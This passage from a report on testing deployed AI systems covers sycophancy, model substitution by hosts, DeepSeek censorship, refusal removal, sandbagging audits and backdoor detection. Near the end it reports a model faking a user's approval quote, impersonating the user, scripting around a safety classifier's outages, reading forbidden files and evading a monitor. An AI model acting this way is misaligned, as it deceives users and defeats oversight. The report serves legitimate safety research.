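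Summaries that included both speakers produced less sycophancy than extracted notes at every length tested, so shortening the text doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. Replacing Mem0's notes with such summaries cut the sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved scores on a separate recall test. Bensal and colleagues caution that their summaries had no way to resolve contradictions as a user's history grew, so they aren't a finished replacement.

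The evidence therefore supports both explanations, for different parts of the effect. The susceptibility is in the weights, since the same profile strongly affected GPT-4o Mini but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6. But the memory system can determine whether that susceptibility shows up, since the user's moral views had little effect on GPT-5.2 when it could read the whole conversation. For recent models on moral questions, the memory system looks like the larger factor.

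An open-weight study can reproduce much of this. The Meta study included two Llama models, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, reached 69.8% with Mem0. But an open-weight study can't reproduce the notes that ChatGPT or Claude would have written. Jain and colleagues wanted to test commercial assistants' memory but couldn't, because the API doesn't expose it. None of these experiments measured how sycophantic those products become with their own memory.

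### When a conversation gets long

Long conversations can also weaken safeguards, even without stored memory. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows, meaning that the model's learned behavior becomes less dependable on long inputs.

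Later measurements suggest that answers can become less safe even in a short conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one, which a test of only the first turn would have missed.

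The kind of follow-up made a large difference. After a safe first answer, users got unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time when they compared themselves with other people and 21.5% of the time when they asked about obtaining a drug. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) found something similar in mental health conversations with three models, which crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the pressure followed a fixed script and 4.64 turns when the tester adapted to their answers.

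These results suggest that what accumulates in a conversation matters more than its length. Evidence on length alone is mixed. In the Meta study, 32,000 tokens of technical conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points on average. Jain and colleagues also used unrelated conversations, which raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Neither study tested whether these conversations affected refusals of dangerous requests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that length is hard to isolate because a longer exchange also contains more pressure from the user and more of the model's own earlier answers. Researchers could separate these effects by adding neutral turns to some conversations and hostile turns to others, and open weights are enough for this.

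OpenAI has since reported improvements. It put the reliability of an updated GPT-5 at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% on deliberately difficult tests, but it gave no starting rate. If that means the share of safe responses rose by half, the share was at most 67% beforehand, so the 95% figure evidently doesn't hold on the harder tests.

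The May update included new training and a safeguard outside the weights. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use in a later chat. With the update, safe responses across multiple conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant. An open-weight model doesn't come with this safeguard, so testing one with a dangerous request spread over several separate chats could reveal failures that ChatGPT would prevent.

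The summaries also complicate tests of ChatGPT itself, because it can still use earlier context for these limited safety purposes when memory is off. A researcher who sends hundreds of prompts about self-harm from one account may therefore get more cautious answers toward the end, even in a new chat with memory off.

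## Is the model being served the one that was released or tested?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers reached the model through a company's servers and trusted the name on the request. A researcher who has downloaded the weights knows which file is running, while one who uses a company's servers knows only what the provider calls the model. The provider can keep that name and change what runs at the endpoint, the network address where it serves the model.

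### How one name comes to cover several systems

Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, and many companies do. Parikh's *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that prices for the same model can differ thirtyfold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to such hosts. Hosts can cut costs through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at four bits, so it needs fewer chips. The rounding also changes some of the model's answers. Of the seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026), only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it serves each model.

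It isn't clear how much quantization affects safety. Tech Policy Press' *the model you audit is not the model you ship* reports that compressed models look fine on the usual tests but produce unprompted stereotypes in 24% to 27% of answers to open questions. The rate hardly changed with the amount of compression, though, so these figures alone don't show that compression caused the stereotypes.

The software that runs the weights also matters. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing the AI systems that businesses buy, lists limits that depend on the host, such as the maximum answer length, the number of images per request and the program that reads the model's tool calls. If that program can't read a call, the agent does nothing, and a safety test could attribute the absence of harm to the model instead of the software fault. *IBIB* found no documented case of a host's limit being mistaken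 for a model's in a published benchmark, but leaderboards don't keep the records that would reveal one.

Some endpoints add text that the customer never sees, and the number of input tokens billed can reveal it. Parikh asked many models "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, with no system prompt. The bill showed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. The number of extra tokens was the same for every message, and most of them came from a cache, so Grok 4.7 apparently receives the same long text each time. Outsiders can't read that text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter added it. Some added information doesn't appear in the billed token count. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date although the bill showed only 11 tokens, so the date must have reached it some other way.

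Filters differ between hosts too. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

Finally, a provider can keep the same name for successive models. DeepSeek used "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. It listed these releases in its public notes, so they aren't "silent updates" as Abraham and Bucknall use the term, which covers only undisclosed changes. But if a paper identifies the model only as "deepseek-chat", readers have to work out from the date which model it tested.

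### DeepSeek's censorship, inside and outside the weights

DeepSeek offers a rare chance to compare released weights with their maker's own products. In January 2025, it published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It also sells access through an API and runs a free chat website. Users soon noticed that R1 avoided subjects the Chinese government censors.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for this censorship in the model itself. They drew 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions about them from GPT-4o, Reddit and Twitter. They removed any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, so that an ordinary refusal to explain bomb-making wouldn't count as political censorship. They then kept only the 10,030 questions that R1 censored, so its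 100% censorship rate on this set doesn't measure how common the behavior is.

A second set of questions gives a better measure because the researchers generated 30 new questions for each topic without checking R1's answers first. R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. Even on the least censored topic, the Great Leap Forward, it censored two-thirds of the questions. R1 seldom refused outright. In 97% of the censored answers in the original set, it skipped its reasoning and went straight to a stock statement favorable to China.

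Naseh and colleagues report that the censorship persists when someone runs R1 privately, where DeepSeek has no filter in place. The weights also contain much of the missing information. When the researchers started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, it answered 97.86% of the questions it had censored. The AI company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics. Its version, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions.

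DeepSeek's other models behaved quite differently. V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in training R1, censored about 13% of the same questions when the researchers reached it through Azure. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs censored at most 0.30%. All six have "DeepSeek-R1" in their names and are much easier to run than the full model, so a researcher who downloaded one to study R1 would have found almost no censorship. Small models can still learn to censor. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples, the small model they trained censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

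Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's own API. In February and March 2025, they asked it, mostly in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. The API blocked 12 topics (1.9%), returning the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and nothing for eight. For another 72 (about 11%), R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's words. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

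The two kinds of censorship add up to 13%, far below the rates in *R1dacted*. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of censorship. Naseh and colleagues count an answer that recites the official position on Taiwan as censored, but Qiu and colleagues would count it as normal because it mentions Taiwan.

The definitions don't explain why R1's censored answers in *R1dacted* nearly always came without reasoning, while the API returned on-topic reasoning for every question it didn't block. DeepSeek may have been serving something slightly different from the published weights, or a request to "comment on this social issue" may make R1 more likely to reason. Sending the same 646 requests to the downloaded model would help show which.

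The clearest evidence of a filter outside the weights comes from DeepSeek's website, which was running V3 when Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested it in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They used an automated browser to type 80 sensitive questions into five Chinese chat services, including DeepSeek's, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the server. They asked each question five times in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese.

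The services blocked some questions before the model answered and cut off some answers partway through. The researchers could recover part of the removed text because it had already reached the browser. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, reported in a summary of the study that DeepSeek's blocked answers were on average nearly as long as its completed ones. In the blocked cases, the model was writing an answer and a separate filter removed it.

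The input and output filters also behaved differently when the researchers repeated a question. In Chinese, DeepSeek's input filter blocked the same questions in all five runs. Output filters were much less predictable. Lantern reports that, across all the services, they removed the answers to 349 questions at least once, but to only 29 of those in every run. This is probably because the model words its answer differently in each run, and only some versions contain something that triggers the filter.

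Someone who studied only the downloaded R1 would have found the censorship in its weights but missed the website's filters. They might also have expected retraining like Perplexity's to fix the product, when a filter could still delete the new answers. Someone who used only the website and watched answers disappear could have concluded that the censorship was all in the filter and that downloading the model would avoid it. Downloading would have avoided most of the censorship with V3, but much of it would have remained with R1.

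Researchers with only API access still can't always tell whether censorship comes from a model's weights or from a filter on the server. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes on sensitive prompts. The errors suggest a server filter, but the paper acknowledges that it may not fully separate filtering from censorship in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes the same point about closed models in general, and describes R1's censorship as more than a removable layer over the model, but not permanent.

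None of these studies sent the same questions to the weights, the API and the website, so nobody can calculate how much of DeepSeek's censorship each layer adds. The rates are also from early 2025, and DeepSeek has released newer models since.

### Testing whether an endpoint runs the right model

With open weights, an outsider can compare an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Because models usually answer with some randomness, even two copies of the same model will produce different text. The test therefore checks whether the endpoint's answers differ from the trusted copy's answers more than the answers within each set differ from one another.

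The auditor sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of a pair is the number of positions at which both texts have the same character. Let $s_{RR}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, $s_{EE}$ the average between two from the endpoint, and $s_{RE}$ the average between one of each. The distance between the two systems is

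$$D = s_{RR} + s_{EE} - 2s_{RE}$$

If all three averages are 12 matching characters, $D$ is zero. If answers from different sources match in only 9 positions on average and the other two averages stay at 12, $D = 12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. To check whether chance could explain such a value, the auditor can pool all the answers, randomly split them into two groups and recalculate $D$, repeating this many times. If the original $D$ is larger than nearly all the recalculated values, that is evidence that the systems differ.

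In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantization in a median of 77.4% of attempts. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

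Later work found that the test can miss a changed model and can also flag an unchanged one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that in most cases the test detected quantization of smaller models only about 5% of the time, roughly as often as a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag an unchanged model. Unchanged copies of the same model could also look quite different if they ran on different inference software. A newer method, the rank-based uniformity test, uses more information. *DiFR* (2025) explains that it checks how highly a local copy of the model would have ranked each token the endpoint chose.

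Adding a system prompt can make both methods report a substituted model when the weights haven't changed. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentProv*, model equality testing gave false alarms 67% of the time, and the rank-based test did so 53% of the time. Their own method looks at which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three ways to create a calendar event. These preferences come largely from training, and a new system prompt seldom changes them. The method had a 7% false alarm rate and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

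A test that mistakes a changed system prompt for changed weights can still give a useful warning about safety. Anthropic's tests of the claude.ai prompt showed that a system prompt can prevent most of a model's failures, so a host that adds or drops one can serve the right weights and still make the model considerably more or less safe. *AgentProv* is better for catching a host that has swapped the model, but a test that also reacts to the prompt may be better for checking whether old safety results still apply.

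Parikh ran both kinds of test in October 2026 on 96 endpoints serving 13 open-weight models through OpenRouter, at a total cost of $7.20. One test identifies the model from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. With 40 answers, the method picks the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. These four didn't:

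| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of the claimed model, of 94 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | A different model |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Consistent with reasoning turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The evidence that the Maverick endpoint wasn't serving Maverick is very strong. Its four answers to a typical question were about 1,100 times as likely to come from Gemma 4 as from Maverick. It also identified itself as Gemma 4, and the token counts it billed matched Gemma 4's. For the DeepSeek endpoint, the ratio is only about 1.3, which barely favors one model over the other. Using the developer's own API doesn't guarantee a clean match either, as the Mistral endpoint shows.

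The other test compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. It found that 22 of the 96 endpoints behaved measurably differently from their peers, but 18 of those still matched the advertised model. The audit firmly established a different model at only one endpoint. A difference between two endpoints isn't proof of different weights, because they can also differ in how often they use a model's reasoning mode. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning mode on at least 99% of requests, three never did, and one did so on 38%.

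These results don't measure safety, since what a model refuses can't be inferred from its favorite smell. They also don't apply to every kind of seller. Wang and colleagues cite a separate audit of companies that resell access to leading models, in which 45.8% of the 24 endpoints tested failed an identity check. One model sold as GPT-5 was really GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

### Matching a safety report to a product

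For a closed model, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare with, so they depend on what the provider publishes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. To connect a safety evaluation to the deployed system, a reader needs the exact version the developer tested, a matching identifier in the API and a clear account of which changes call for a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies supplied all three.

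The paper also reports four small experiments on live systems. One compared different endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and another compared languages within a single deployment. A third examined answers that redirect the user to something safer without refusing, which would be misclassified in a test that only counts refusals. The last repeated the same requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness. Behavior varied across endpoints, languages, types of response and time. The paper doesn't attribute this variation to any particular mechanism, because no public information links these systems to a tested version.

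A changed answer on day 20 may reflect server load rather than an update to the model. Even with randomness turned off, a server groups requests differently when it is busy, which slightly changes the arithmetic and can change the answer. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests under these conditions.

Abraham and Bucknall found the same gap in a separate sample of nine developers. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the tested version was the one being served. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't match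 the names to the dated version. None of the seven companies that run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot uses.

Labeling each model version with a hash is an easy fix for part of this problem. The hosting company Replicate already does this. A hash is a short code computed from the version's contents, so any change to them produces a new code. But a hash of the model wouldn't cover a filter or prompt that runs outside it, and in July a new classifier alone changed Fable 5's scores. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose that providers log every change to prompts, classifiers, routing and tools, and repeat their full evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount.

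With a complete log, outsiders would know when to test again, but they would still have to evaluate each new version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML 2026 paper, proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. For a closed product, outsiders can run these evaluations only if the provider keeps giving them access.

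## What do bare weights reveal that a product hides?

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep testing it without the provider's permission and can look inside it while it runs. Most outside evaluators can do neither. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they typically have black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the answers but can't see the weights or the calculations in between.

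### What access to the weights allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes white-box access, which lets evaluators read a model's activations, calculate how small changes inside it would alter the output, and fine-tune it toward any goal they choose. The paper rates this as the level of access that allows the most accurate evaluations. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk for a closed developer, because activations can help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. This risk doesn't apply to open-weight models, since their weights are already public.

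Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives a good example of reading activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activations at one point in a text into a plain English description. In one coding session, the model could not run code but told the user that one strategy had won in its test runs. The tool's description at that point was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone, but the activations add some evidence that the model represented the claim as false while making it and wasn't merely confused.

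In another test, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and it behaved well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool repeatedly described the model as treating the exchange as a graded exercise. Someone who saw only the answers would have had less reason to wonder whether it would behave as well with a real user. Another trained model writes these descriptions, so they can be wrong, and all the activations came from an early version of Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can try this with any open-weight model, but not with Claude.

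People who run the weights also control all of the model's input, including the start of its answer. Naseh and colleagues got past R1's censorship by writing the start of its reasoning. Anthropic's auditors use similar techniques on Claude, but the company doesn't let commercial users write the start of Claude's reasoning.

Finally, researchers can repeat an experiment exactly with a downloaded model. Gray Swan, which tests Claude against prompt injection, found that some of its earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had used thinking because Anthropic's API had begun turning it on by default. The mistake could matter a lot, because in the corrected tests Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 19% of attempts with thinking and 40% without it. Default settings can change in open-source software too, but a researcher can keep the old version along with the weights and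 rerun the test years later.

### Measuring what refusals hide

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. To find out, a tester has to ask a version that doesn't refuse, which means either getting a helpful-only version from the developer or removing the refusals from a copy of the weights.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested models before and after removing their refusals. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters (another word for weights) and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Their software removes refusals either by briefly training the model further or by editing its weights to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing.

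One test measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The software also reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, so it gets an answer even when the model's likeliest response is a refusal. The other test asks openly dangerous questions and measures how often the model complies. Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate of how much dangerous help someone could get:

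$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

The safety gap is this value after removal minus the value before it.

Accuracy on biology rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The refusal training had suppressed dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

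The gap widens with size mainly because larger models know more. If every model went from 5% compliance to 95%, the gap would be $0.55 \times 0.90$, or about 0.50, for the smallest Llama model and $0.85 \times 0.90$, or about 0.77, for the largest. These figures are only illustrative, since the real compliance rates varied. Before removal, the score stayed below 0.05 for most models and hardly rose with size. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose original version complied with far more dangerous requests than the others did. Anyone who tested only the original models could have concluded that a 405-billion-parameter model was about as safe to release as a 1-billion-parameter one.

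The formula probably understates how quickly the danger grows. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, 55% accuracy means it can answer 40% of the questions, and 85% means it can answer 80%. The share it can answer then doubles between the smallest and largest models, although accuracy rises by only about half.

The estimate could also be too high, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. The multiplication assumes that the model is as accurate at guiding someone through making a weapon as it is at answering harmless biology questions, but these are different abilities. The method used to remove refusals also matters. Models given further training scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, while edited models did about as well as the originals. A tester who removes refusals clumsily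 could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

The study covers two model families from 2024, neither with safeguards designed to resist removal, and the team could test the largest Llama model with only one of the two methods. It's still strong evidence that a model can contain a lot of harmful knowledge even if it rarely gives harmful answers.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

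Developers can run the same comparison on closed models. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that they should do so and publish both results. The test without safeguards estimates the harm that someone could do after getting around them, and the test with safeguards estimates how hard that would be. Neither is enough to decide how to release a model, because the right decision depends on the combination:

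| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe to offer through an API or as open weights | May be safe for now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe through an API, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Their example from March 2025 covers four models, all since replaced by newer ones. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 harmless multiple-choice chemistry questions. They then tested refusals with 39 dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10% to 15%, or about four to six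 requests each.

Suppose accuracy above 60% is too dangerous. Then GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release. OpenAI could have offered o1 through an API but had to protect its weights from theft, and the other two models might have been safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, none of the models is too dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are mainly a warning about its successors. Bowen and colleagues don't treat this as a real safety verdict, and 39 requests are too few to support one. But the example shows that o1 and GPT-4o looked the same on one test and completely different on the other.

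A company that has tested only its guarded product won't know how much harm its model could do if somebody got around the refusals. One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it always refuses. The first argument is reasonable for a single release, but the second fails if anybody gets around the refusals.

Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards, and that independent evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on. Anthropic now does some of what they asked for. It says it has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For Mythos 5.1, it also had a helpful-only version run simulated influence campaigns on social media. The median score out of 32 was 29.5 for suppressing votes, up from 24.0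 for Mythos 5, and 28.5 for inflaming social divisions, up from 23.5. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the helpful-only version.

### When a model hides what it can do

Removing refusals doesn't help if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately gives wrong answers. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators with full access to the weights could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025).

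One team prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. It gave the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models. It judged one of the five models correctly, but would have judged three correctly by calling them all honest. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three honest models.

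The investigators couldn't identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts because these models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers convincingly. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests. But they also fired on double negatives, so the investigators didn't know when to trust them.

In the next phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

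This is more encouraging than it looks from the score, because an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is only has to find out what it can do after the training, not whether it was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training routinely. The training requires a correct example from the same kind of test, since examples from other tests didn't work. A model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might also be harder to fix than one that researchers trained to respond to a password.

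Other evidence on looking inside models is mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools for finding hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another. They did worse than the best tools that used only prompts and answers. An evaluator who has the weights can still use black-box methods, so having the weights is never a disadvantage, but better ways of asking questions may currently help more than seeing the activations.

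A newer approach examines the weights without running the model, mainly to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to read another network's weights. It gave a compromised model a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 93% of the time for one type of backdoor absent from its training data, and 81% of the time for a wider range of attacks, including some designed to evade this kind of check.

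In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave AI models the raw weights of small language models and asked them to identify the poisoned one. In all ten runs, OpenAI's Astra found the model poisoned during training. It found a model poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven of ten runs, but usually misidentified the problem, concluding that the model had learned to stop writing early. These methods might help decide which downloaded models deserve a closer look, but they can't yet replace running the model.

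### What open-weight research can't do yet

Access to a model's weights helps attackers as well as researchers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. They cover training data, resistance to tampering, testing, gradual release, and tracking where models go after release.

Resistance to tampering is the hardest of these to be optimistic about. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defenses that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

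Filtering the training data looks more promising, because fine-tuning can't easily add knowledge that a model never learned. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing material on a whole scientific field can leave a model lastingly ignorant of it. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Filtering has worked less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking skills without losing the ability to defend against attacks.

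Tools such as web search can supply information that was successfully filtered out of a model's training data. One model trained without material on biological threats still answered questions about them well when researchers put a textbook or scientific paper in its input. A study of the bare weights would correctly find that the model lacks this knowledge, but a product that gives the model web search might still answer the questions well.

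Few developers publish tests of what happens when someone modifies their models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, none mentioned training against tampering, and only gpt-oss's included tests of harmful fine-tuning. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Because the weights are public, outsiders can run many of the missing tests themselves, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen.

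### Why the model matters behind good safeguards

The bare model's behavior can matter even when a company's product has strong classifiers. One reason is that a thief or a dishonest employee could take the weights without the classifiers, and the company could not then repair the stolen copies. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o when it became sycophantic, but Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss, which was getting more than 3 million downloads a month.

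Many paying customers also use the model without some of the product's layers. The safety instructions on claude.ai don't apply to businesses that connect through the API, so Anthropic urges developers to add comparable safeguards. A counseling app that ignored this advice would rely on the bare model, which handled the simulated self-harm conversations much worse than the claude.ai version did.

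The most serious problem is that a misuse classifier is meant to detect dangerous users, so it can miss harm the model causes during an innocent task. Anthropic says the extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 target misuse by bad actors, such as someone developing a biological weapon. They aren't designed to detect an agent that exceeds its instructions while tidying up files.

Anthropic looks for that kind of behavior in its alignment assessment, which mostly tests the model itself, with various prompts and harnesses, rather than the finished products. The assessment includes the full version of the automated behavioral audit that Anthropic also used to test fallbacks. It ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. The AI investigator could play the user, write the system prompt and provide tools, some of them connected to real sandboxed computers. Mythos 5.1 did slightly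 worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. But it was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass a step that required human approval, and it more readily accepted users' unproven claims to have permission for something harmful.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the model. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish its task. In one case, it needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user. In another, a subagent (a second copy of the model working under it) refused to post a code review without the user's instruction, and Fable 5.1 then started a new one and claimed to be the user.

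A rate below 0.01% could still mean up to 100 incidents per million completions. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing its own goals in these cases, but that may not reassure a user who lost files.

Product layers can stop some of these actions, though the layers that look for bioweapons can't. As in the simulated bank, blocking an action doesn't stop the model from trying. Auto mode, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions before they happen, made the model's claim to be the user fail and stopped it from launching another agent with permission checks turned off. During an outage of the auto mode classifier, a near-final version of the model wrote a script for getting around future outages and saved it for reuse.

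At least one such tendency can be traced to training. Some computer-use practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test on different computers, Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model that Anthropic tested tried to guess credentials every time. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or left an obvious way to cheat. It removed them from future training runs, which should help later models, though Mythos 5.1 had already learned from them.

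How much protection a monitor provides also depends on how well the model can hide what it is doing. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task alongside its assigned work without making an AI monitor suspicious. It succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read the model's reasoning and about 25% when it couldn't. Nothing suggests that the model does this without being instructed to.

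The assessment has gaps. Most sessions are in English, and Anthropic reports limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. The assessment also missed a behavior that an outside partner caught. The partner had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to see. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing and nobody had noticed.

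## Can outsiders study the deployed system itself?

The compiler case shows that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, but the developer decides how much of the product they can reach. Access ranges from using a chat window to spending weeks with a company's internal data. Deeper access usually lets them separate more of the layers, but fewer people get it, and the company has more say over what they publish.

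### From the chat window to the API

Anyone with an account can test the product as a user. These tests include everything a customer gets, such as the real system prompt, memory and filters, but these all act at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Ablove and colleagues isolated the filter on DeepSeek's website because it deleted text that had already reached the browser. If the filter had stopped that text on the server, it would have been much harder to tell whether the filter or the model had withheld it.

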